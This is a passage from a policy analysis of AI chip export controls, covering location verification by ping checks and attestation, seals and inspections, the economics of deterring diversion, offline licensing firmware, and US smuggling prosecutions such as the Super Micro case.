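Timing is a more serious problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal takes to travel between countries. If the operator ran the program 1% faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this weakness and suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an operator cannot prepare for all of them. A much shorter program would probably help more, if it could still tell the chips apart.

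Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. The fingerprint stayed stable on one chip under full load for six hours and perfectly distinguished that chip from a chip of a different model. This doesn't show that the method can tell two chips of the same model apart. The H200 test is better evidence on that point.

Researchers have found traces of hardware in finished AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes how the research group UnemploymentLabs compared the published weights of several Chinese models with the patterns that different chips leave when they generate a model's random starting values. The group concluded that the developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The method can identify a family of chips but not an individual chip or its location,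 and the developers may have rented the chips abroad.

### When no reply comes

A chip that is switched off or packed in a crate cannot reply, so one that disappears before its first report looks the same as one still in a warehouse.

Ping checks would have been more useful in the Malaysian case described earlier if the smuggler had switched on the 2,400 chips he installed to fool inspectors. The verifier would have received fast replies from Malaysia until all the chips stopped replying at about the same time. With weekly checks, it would have noticed the missing replies within about a week, perhaps while the chips were still in transit.

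A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure, although perhaps less often than the 2% a year assumed earlier. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose one or two a day. A verifier could accept that many silent chips with little investigation, but 2,400 in one afternoon would justify a phone call and perhaps a visit.

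A smuggler could stay below that threshold by removing a few chips at a time and reporting them as broken. The verifier would then have to ask for the broken chips, as with the failed parts that technicians keep after a repair.

If someone copies a chip's secret key, a computer near the landmark can send fast replies with valid signatures while the chip itself is in another country. This is worse than getting no reply, because the replies look normal to the verifier. Research published in 2025 and 2026 indicates that attestation keys in commercial hardware are not reliably secret from someone with physical access to the machine.

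Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia's confidential computing, the security features that include attestation, is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to extract each chip's key. Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips would need 2,400 keys. If extracting each one takes days in a laboratory, ping checks would still deter most large smuggling operations. But a firmware flaw that revealed every key for a chip model would make the checks useless for that model.

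### What seals and inspectors add

A seal on the tray helps protect the key, because an intruder usually has to open the tray to extract the key physically. Attestation shows which chip is replying, which a seal on the tray cannot do. If a chip is not replying, an inspector can find out why.

| Event | Result of the ping check | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ships working chips to a forbidden country | Fast replies stop | An inspector finds empty slots |
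| The operator leaves chips in a warehouse | No replies | An inspector counts them and switches some on |
| A smuggler leaves replicas in place of the chips | No valid signatures | An inspector asks for a signature on the spot |
| An intruder opens a tray and copies a key | Normal replies | The seal shows damage |
| A cable fails | No replies | A technician repairs it and the replies resume |

The combination is weakest when an intruder copies a key, because the inspector may find the evidence too late. If the engineers copy the key in March and the inspector finds the broken seal in June, the operator may have had three months to use the chip elsewhere while a computer sent replies in its place. The verifier can then stop accepting the key, but it cannot undo that use. An electronic seal that reports an opening immediately would shorten the delay, and an enclosure that erases the key could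 prevent the copying.

If the engineers restore the seal perfectly, neither the seal nor the ping check will reveal the tampering, so inspectors have good reason to check some chips that reply normally. An inspector at the rack could request a signature from a chip and then have a technician disconnect the chip. If replies signed with its key kept arriving, someone would have to have a copy of the key.

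Inspectors do not always have to travel. Avellar proposes that the US authorities ask for randomly chosen chips by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An operator whose chips are already in China would have trouble meeting the deadline. Staff there would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and could have the chip produce a signature if they had the equipment to run it.

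Sending a chip to the verifier seems easier for a server with removable chips than for an NVL72, where the operator might have to send a whole board. Removing a chip also breaks the tray's seal, so checking that one chip is still in the country would interrupt the continuity of knowledge for the other chips in the tray. For a sealed tray, it would be better for the verifier to send someone to inspect it on site.

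In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of location checks for AI chips. CSET identified ping-based verification and physical inspections as the two best methods, and its cost-benefit analysis found ping-based verification more cost-effective. It concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of inspections.

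That conclusion is plausible for chips in normal use, because most of them would reply on time and would not need a visit. It is less convincing for chips that have not yet reached a data centre, and it assumes that most keys are still secret. If inspectors found even a few copied keys, the verifier would have to go back to checking a large share of the chips in person.

### The case against tracking

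Technology companies and some policy analysts have argued against a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues mainly that tracking would not work at scale. Smugglers could route the signals through other computers or turn the feature off, while honest companies would pay for the system and report false alarms.

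Hoefer is right that an operator can turn the feature off, and that a missing signal would not prove smuggling. But relaying a signal through another computer can only add delay, unless the operator also has the chip's key. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter smuggling, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an imperfect check could give investigators an early warning.

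Supporters also point out that location tracking already exists. Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security purposes. This shows that tracking is practical in a large fleet, but not that it works against a dishonest operator, because Google controls the data centres and has no reason to deceive itself.

Honest companies would face a burden, though probably not because of the landmarks. If a million exported chips failed at a rate of 0.45% a year, about 4,500 a year would permanently stop replying for innocent reasons, and somebody would have to account for each one. Some legitimate sites have no internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says these sites could have periodic on-site audits instead. That is reasonable, but it would mean more work for inspectors, and a smuggler might claim to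 need an offline site.

Hoefer also objects that a chip's location is often weak evidence of who benefits from it. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but enforcing export rules that depend on the country still requires some way to check where the chip is, and the seller can investigate the customer separately.

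Critics also worry that tracking would make data centres less secure, and Lava's discovery gives them some support. According to The Vanguard USA, Lava found more than 12,000 chips from nearly 300 organisations through the same exposed monitoring tool, and a flaw in the tool let outsiders crash the monitoring. A ping check needs to reveal much less, since the chip only has to sign a random number. But any new service that accepts outside messages can have flaws, and a central register of chip locations would be valuable to spies.

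The CAIS Action Fund replies that operators already collect detailed data on each chip's power use and temperature, so confirming a chip is within 50 miles of its registered site is a modest addition. It also says the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The comparison is fair on privacy, but the 50-mile figure is optimistic. Fifty miles is about 80 km, so the chip's reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, and the landmark would have to be close by. Checking only which country the chip is in would often require fewer landmarks and reveal less.

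The hardest objection to answer is about trust. At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. Transformer describes the worry that buyers in other countries might also distrust American chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are less capable.

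As supporters point out, a ping check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Nvidia could let independent experts examine the firmware to confirm that it only signs replies. But the chip would accept later updates, and a foreign buyer would have to trust that none of them adds a way to switch the chip off.

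## Why does detection fail to deter without a penalty?

A verifier with good seals, cameras and location checks might learn within a day that an operator has sent its AI chips to a forbidden country. But the operator would still have the chips, and whether it worries about discovery depends on what the verifier, or a government backing it, would do next.

Arms-control specialists have long recognised this problem. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote, "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation," in a passage that The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reprints. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called the 1961 article's title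 the fundamental question of arms-control compliance.

Research on AI chips often leaves open how to respond once a violation is detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists among its limitations that it treats detection as the endpoint and does not specify what response would deter violations.

### When does a penalty deter?

Suppose an operator cares only about its expected profit. The threat of a penalty deters it when

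p × s × F > G,

where p is the chance that the verifier detects a violation, s is the chance that a penalty follows detection, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the operator gains from the violation.

The condition above comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. His model uses a single probability that an offence ends in a conviction. The condition splits this probability into p and s because seals and cameras can raise the chance of detection but can't make a government act on a detection.

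Suppose an operator can gain $10 million by diverting a batch of chips, and the fine is $50 million.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that a penalty follows (s) | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $2.4 million | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | $2.5 million | No |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | $23.8 million | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | $11.3 million | Yes |

If the fine is five times the gain from a violation, but only one detected violation in 20 leads to a fine, even perfect detection leaves the expected penalty at a quarter of the gain. If half of detected violations lead to a fine, a verifier can miss more than half of all violations and still deter the operator. At 95% detection, deterrence requires a fine for more than about 21% of detected violations. A verifier that already detects this much should therefore make penalties more likely before it buys better cameras.

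A government could instead raise the fine. At p = 0.95 and s = 0.05, the fine would have to exceed about $210 million. A law could easily set a fine that high, but a shell company with $1 million in the bank can't pay more than $1 million. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict offenders. They may be especially reluctant if the punishment seems excessive, so a larger F can reduce s.

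The gain can change too. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone has demonstrated it, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If the gain is the value of the capability minus the cost of getting it, the gain rises as the cost falls, and a fine that is large enough today may be too small in three years. But an actor that needs fewer chips may be able to get them legally, which would make smuggling less attractive.

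### Certainty and severity

Under this condition, a 10% chance of a $100 million fine deters as much as a certain $10 million fine. Becker's full model also accounts for attitudes to risk. A cautious company would fear the rare, large fine more, while a company that likes risk would fear the certain one more.

Raising a fine costs almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders takes money. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the best policy in Becker's model would be to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily. But Becker cites two early studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, of seven serious crimes across US states, and both found that a higher chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than a harsher punishment did. In his model, this means offenders tend to like risk.

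These studies support making penalties more certain, but they measured convictions, which combine p and s, so they don't show that detection would deter anyone if convictions rarely followed. They also concern crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a company that trades in chips may weigh risks and gains more carefully than a burglar does.

Later work gives another reason to doubt that harsher sentences reduce crime. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) summarises research by the economist Michael Mueller-Smith, who found that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals. This finding concerns people already imprisoned, so it is weak evidence about whether the threat of prison deters others, and it is even less relevant to corporate fines.

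The condition also leaves out delay. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $50 million fine five years from now is equivalent to a fine of about $31 million today. An employee who expects to leave the company within two years may not care about the fine at all.

This calculation also omits mistaken punishment. If honest operators face a chance e of the same penalty, for example because their seals break by themselves, staying honest lowers the expected penalty by only (ps − e)F. Punishing every broken seal can therefore weaken deterrence.

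### Inspection games

So far, p has been a fixed number. In practice, an inspector chooses when to visit and an operator chooses when to cheat, and each tries to anticipate the other. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty et al., 1996), the aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces legal behaviour.

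von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to watch. In the simplest case, there are two half-years and one inspection. The operator can see whether the inspector has already come. A violation gains it $10 million, and the inspector always detects a violation that happens in the same half-year as the visit.

Let x be the chance that the inspector comes in the first half-year, and let L be the operator's net loss, in millions of dollars, if it gets caught. Cheating in the first half-year is worth 10(1 − x) − Lx on average. Alternatively, the operator can wait and cheat in the second half-year if the inspector has already been, which is worth 10x. The inspector does best by making these two options equally attractive, so

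x = 10 / (20 + L).

If detection always leads to a $50 million fine and the operator keeps its $10 million gain, L is 40. The inspector should then visit in the first half-year with a probability of one in six, and the operator's expected gain from cheating is about $1.7 million. If detection leads to the fine only half the time, L falls to 15 and the expected gain rises to $2.9 million.

If only 5% of detected violations lead to the fine, an operator that gets caught is still $7.5 million ahead on average. It would cheat even if it knew the inspector was coming that day, so no inspection schedule can deter it.

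Even when getting caught always brings a fine, the operator expects some profit in this game because it can cheat safely after the inspector's only visit. Von Stengel shows that an inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the operator then behaves legally while inspections remain. A verifier should therefore keep the operator from learning that the year's last visit is over.

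Two countries that agree to limit AI development have no court above them to impose a fine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models such an agreement as a game between two powers and examines when neither would gain from secretly violating it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a similar game in which the penalty for secretly breaking a pause is that the other country restarts its own AI development.

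In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and both resume the race. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. A chance this low is enough because, in the example, timely detection always leads both countries to resume the race.

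The response therefore has to be credible, meaning that the other country must prefer restarting to waiting once it discovers a violation. In the example, restarting recovers strategic value worth 1.2 and adds spending and risk equivalent to 0.8, so the threat is credible. If the added spending and risk outweighed the recovered value, the cheating country could expect its rival to complain but not restart.

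The response also has to come in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme by the country that is behind could catch up in 12 months if it began at the start, but in less than six if it began after two years. Cooperation remains possible until about month 19 if the other country can restart immediately, but only until about month 11 if restarting takes two months.

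Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, not as estimates. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which offers little security if one success would be disastrous.

### North Korea removes the seals

North Korea's actions in December 2002 are a rare example of certain detection (p = 1). Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and on-site inspectors. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards.

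On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the facilities. About ten days later, it began removing the seals and disabling the cameras. The IAEA knew at once and made the news public.

North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February, the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The council discussed it in April, expressed concern and took no further action.

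Meanwhile, North Korea restarted its reactor and said it had reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. On 9 October 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions on the country five days later, almost four years after the seals came off.

Better seals would not have helped, because there was nothing left to detect. But the case does not prove that a faster or harsher penalty would have worked. North Korea's leaders may have thought that their survival depended on a nuclear weapon, which would make G enormous. A military attack could have led to a war that devastated South Korea, so the threat to attack was not very credible.

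The United States also had little left to withhold once the oil deliveries stopped. The freeze at Yongbyon had lasted eight years while the oil kept coming, which suggests that the prospect of losing the oil had some effect. Chip sellers likewise have no shipments to withhold from a country that they already refuse to supply.

### Iran takes down the cameras

In June 2022, the IAEA's board penalised Iran mildly, formally criticising it for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal.

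The IAEA again knew immediately, but it could no longer track Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors kept their access to the enrichment plants, so they could report that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, grew from about 43 kg in May 2022 to about 440 kg in June 2025.

That month, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In September, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted came back into force, more than three years after Iran took down the cameras. Inspectors later regained access to some undamaged sites. But in November 2025, the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed facilities and could not verify the highly enriched uranium.

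The bombing and the sanctions were responses to Iran's enrichment and to a wider conflict, so they were not simply a penalty for removing cameras. But they show a weakness in the deterrence condition, which assumes that detection and punishment are independent. In Iran, the board's criticism and the bombing each led to the IAEA losing access, which left it knowing less than before.

A chip operator might likewise respond to a fine by refusing the next inspection. An agreement can reduce this risk by making refusal a violation, with a consequence that the operator cannot block. For example, CNAS suggests withholding renewal of an operating licence when a chip's user refuses a legally required verification.

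### Whom each penalty reaches

Governments and chip sellers have several penalties to choose from, and some of them don't depend on finding the person responsible.

| Consequence | Whom it affects | How soon it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or prosecution | People and companies within a court's reach | Often after years | A shell company has little to lose |
| Loss of future chips and support | Buyers who want more chips, updates or repairs | Within days or months | A one-time buyer may not care |
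| Forfeited deposit | Anyone who paid the deposit | Within weeks, if the terms are clear | Honest buyers have money tied up |
| Liability of the seller | Manufacturers and resellers | After years, though the seller may become careful at once | The seller may lose sight of a resold chip |
| Lapsed operating licence | Whoever holds the chip | When the current licence runs out | The chip has to enforce the licence |

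Fines and prosecution can be severe, and the threat of prison may worry an individual smuggler more than any fine. But both penalties require evidence, a court and a defendant within reach. The authorities usually can't reach a foreign government, or a broker in a country that won't extradite him.

A seller or licensing authority can cut off future supply without a trial. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes how the US Commerce Department can inspect foreign facilities, deny export licences and add companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Losing future supply could be a powerful threat against a cloud company that buys every new generation of chips.

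The threat of stopping shipments is much weaker against a buyer who can use another name. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, yet it has allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The threat also requires detection. The United States now permits some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and could stop them, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence terms are difficult to audit and enforce.

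A deposit avoids having to collect money from a shell company, because the buyer pays before the chips ship. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example deposits $12 million with a neutral bank and loses it in 90% of detected violations. With 95% detection, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.9 × $12 million, or about $10.3 million. That is slightly more than the $10 million gain, so the deposit deters the violation, while a $50 million fine with a 5% chance of enforcement does not.

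The deposit burdens honest buyers too. At 5% interest, tying up $12 million for four years costs about $2.4 million. Buyers would also want protection against a verifier that falsely claims a violation to keep the money. If a broken seal were enough to forfeit the deposit, an honest buyer could lose it because of a faulty seal, so the contract would need a fair way to settle disputes.

Making the seller liable puts the penalty on a company with assets and a reputation to protect. The seller then has a reason to investigate buyers, demand deposits or refuse suspicious orders before shipping. This could work against shell companies because the manufacturer can't easily disappear. It works less well after several resales, when the manufacturer may not know who has the chips. If the law punished sellers even when they had taken reasonable care, they might refuse honest customers in countries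 they consider risky.

### How offline licensing works

An operating licence takes effect on the chip itself, whoever owns it. The best-known version is called offline licensing because the chip can check its permission without an internet connection. CNAS (January 2024) and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) both proposed it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a simple design that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

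1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number and any other information it requires, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles that the chip may run. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. When the chip starts, it first checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. It then looks for a licence in its memory.
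4. The chip checks that the licence is for this chip, that the regulator signed it, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
5. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. If there is no valid licence, the chip refuses to compute.
6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

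Clock cycles are the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, so counting them gives a good measure of how long the chip has been running. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second.

Instead of running time, a licence could limit arithmetic operations, memory accesses or data sent to other chips. Ansari reports RAND's observation that the H100 already counts all three. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

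Petrie's choice of running time seems reasonable if the only aim is to switch chips on or off. But it would not stop an approved owner from using a licensed chip for a forbidden training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could address this by renewing licences only after auditors receive evidence of how the owner used the chip.

The chip's memory limits how short a licence can be. The record of used licences has to be permanent, or an owner could reuse a licence. Petrie suggests storing it in the same kind of one-way memory that prevents a chip from returning to old firmware, but there may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses one bit and 100 are available, licences have to last an average of about 15 days to cover four years. With 30 bits, they have to last about seven weeks.

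Alternatively, the chip could create a fresh random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This requires no permanent record of old licences, but it makes the system more complicated.

An owner might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more, the regulator ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences. A smaller problem with this design is that a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it switches off, so an honest owner's data centre could lose several days of permitted use in a power cut.

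Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features, but it was unclear how much protected memory was free.

The update also has to reach the chips. A manufacturer can install it on new ones before sale, but a smuggler who already has H100s has no reason to install it. Petrie suggests encouraging existing owners to install it by making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a large cloud company, but it wouldn't persuade owners who expect neither.

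### Lowering the gain

Unlike a fine, which deters by raising F, a lapsed licence deters mainly by lowering G, because a chip that stops after three months is worth much less to a smuggler than one that runs for four years. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes offline licensing as a way to limit a chip's usefulness in a restricted region or for a prohibited purpose.

Suppose a shell company's customer pays $5 million for diverted chips and would get $15 million of value from them, spread evenly over four years, for the same $10 million gain as before. The shell company has no assets, so the expected fine is zero. Without licences, the customer gains $10 million even if the verifier detects every diversion.

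Now suppose each chip needs a licence, and that the verifier has a 95% chance of discovering the diversion at the start. If it does, it refuses to renew the licences, and the chips stop after three months. By then, the customer has received about $0.9 million of value for its $5 million and has lost about $4.1 million. The expected result of the scheme is

0.05 × $10 million − 0.95 × $4.1 million ≈ −$3.4 million.

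The scheme now loses money even if no one pays a fine. The verifier doesn't have to find the shell company's owners or persuade a foreign court to act. The same calculation applies to a foreign government that buys the chips for their computing power, although it might accept the loss if three months were enough for its purposes.

In this example, the scheme becomes profitable again if the licences let the chips run for more than about 14 months after the diversion. The real limit would probably be shorter, because AI chips are most valuable when they are new. A customer who had saved up a year's licences would therefore be much harder to deter.

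Licences still require detection. A smuggler can apply under the approved buyer's name and claim that the chips are still in Malaysia. If the regulator renews licences automatically, the chips keep running. The regulator needs location checks or inspections to know which applications to refuse, and Petrie suggests random inspections.

The regulator also has to be willing to refuse to renew a licence. In the example, it must refuse in at least three out of four detected cases to make the scheme unprofitable. That could be difficult if the chips belong to an important ally or also run a hospital's computers. Still, the chips stop working by default if officials hesitate to renew the licence, whereas a fine requires them to act.

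This advantage disappears if the customer can disable the licence check. Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though he thinks these might need expensive equipment and would be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. A software flaw that could be exploited on every chip would restore the full $10 million gain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest offline licensing for less trusted actors and higher-risk situations, but these are the cases where someone is most likely to look for such a flaw.

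## How is chip diversion policed in the United States, and what would new law change?

For now, the United States polices chip diversion with paperwork, inspections and prosecutions, while AI chips that stop working when a signed licence runs out are still a proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and checks on foreign buyers, and the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters keep track of where their most advanced chips are.

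### How many chips reach China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. The research institute is 90% confident that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

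Smugglers have to divert each chip from a lawful supply chain and then sell it to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated diversions and sales separately. To estimate diversions, it added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

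For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After it allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median was about 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two, giving more weight to the first.

The weakest number in this calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

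Almost 90% of the alleged total also comes from two cases, the dummy-server scheme and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips needs explaining, but it doesn't prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

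Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Customs data are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods. Still, smuggling more than $3 billion worth of chips along this route would produce a gap of about this size.

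Even Epoch AI's lower bound for smuggled computing power would be about a fifth of the Chinese total, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's existing computing power. Nvidia has a stronger argument that smuggled chips are less useful. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that Nvidia's spokesman said data centres are complex systems and the company does not support or repair restricted products. That must reduce what a smuggled chip is worth, but buyers in China have reportedly paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so they evidently still find the chips useful.

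### What could have exposed the dummy servers?

The largest prosecution so far shows where each kind of check might have helped. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) announces charges against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to send its servers to China. One has since pleaded guilty. The other two have not been tried, so what follows is the prosecutors' account.

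The scheme began when a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers using false documents that named it as the end user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A visit to the buyer might have exposed the false order, which a seal, a camera or a location check on the servers could not have done. According to the indictment, the company could not store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, which would need about 80 megawatts of power before cooling, at roughly a kilowatt per chip. An inspector could have asked to see the buyer's electricity contract before the first shipment left.

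The servers then went to Taiwan and on to the buyer, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. An ordinary seal on the original crates would not have helped, because a buyer is entitled to open its own deliveries. A camera at the warehouse door could have recorded the boxes leaving, but someone other than the buyer would have had to check the footage.

A location check would have been more useful here, but only with a deadline, because a server that is still boxed cannot respond. If the terms of sale had required every chip to report from its approved site within 30 days of delivery, a missing report would have been suspicious. The group allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, or roughly 16,000 chips at the average price in this case. Reports from all of those chips would have been overdue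 by mid-June.

The smugglers could have switched on each server briefly before repacking it, so that it reported once from the right place. But they would have needed power and an internet connection for thousands of servers, and the reports would still have stopped soon afterwards.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the team counted non-working replicas. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* adds that one auditor was not at the site and received photographs of the staged servers instead. A hard-to-copy seal, registered to each server at the factory, would have made the deception more difficult, and requesting signatures from a few randomly chosen chips would have exposed it.

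In the Commerce Department's own inspection in December 2025, inspectors saw the same replicas with fresh stickers. EconoTimes reports a further allegation that the contractor answered their questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Footage of the relabelling could have helped the inspectors only if they had seen it by then.

Inspectors had some warning that this could happen. In December 2024, an investigation by The Information found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. Gregory Allen of CSIS cited the investigation in testimony to Congress in 2025. The method was public eight months before Super Micro's audit and a year before the Commerce Department's inspection, so an inspection procedure that relied on serial-number stickers was already out of date.

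### Convictions and open cases

The contractor, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

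A judge will sentence the contractor in September 2027, almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. By then, the first diverted chips will be two or three generations old.

In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling AI chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million of their funding came from China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company had been inactive for a decade before it began buying chips and worked from a vacant office suite. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

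The wider Texas investigation relied heavily on ordinary police work. Commerce Department agents stopped one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In New Jersey, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors have charged two other men over related schemes. One of them allegedly helped the smugglers recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and told the inspectors not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

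In June 2026, a judge in a California case sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

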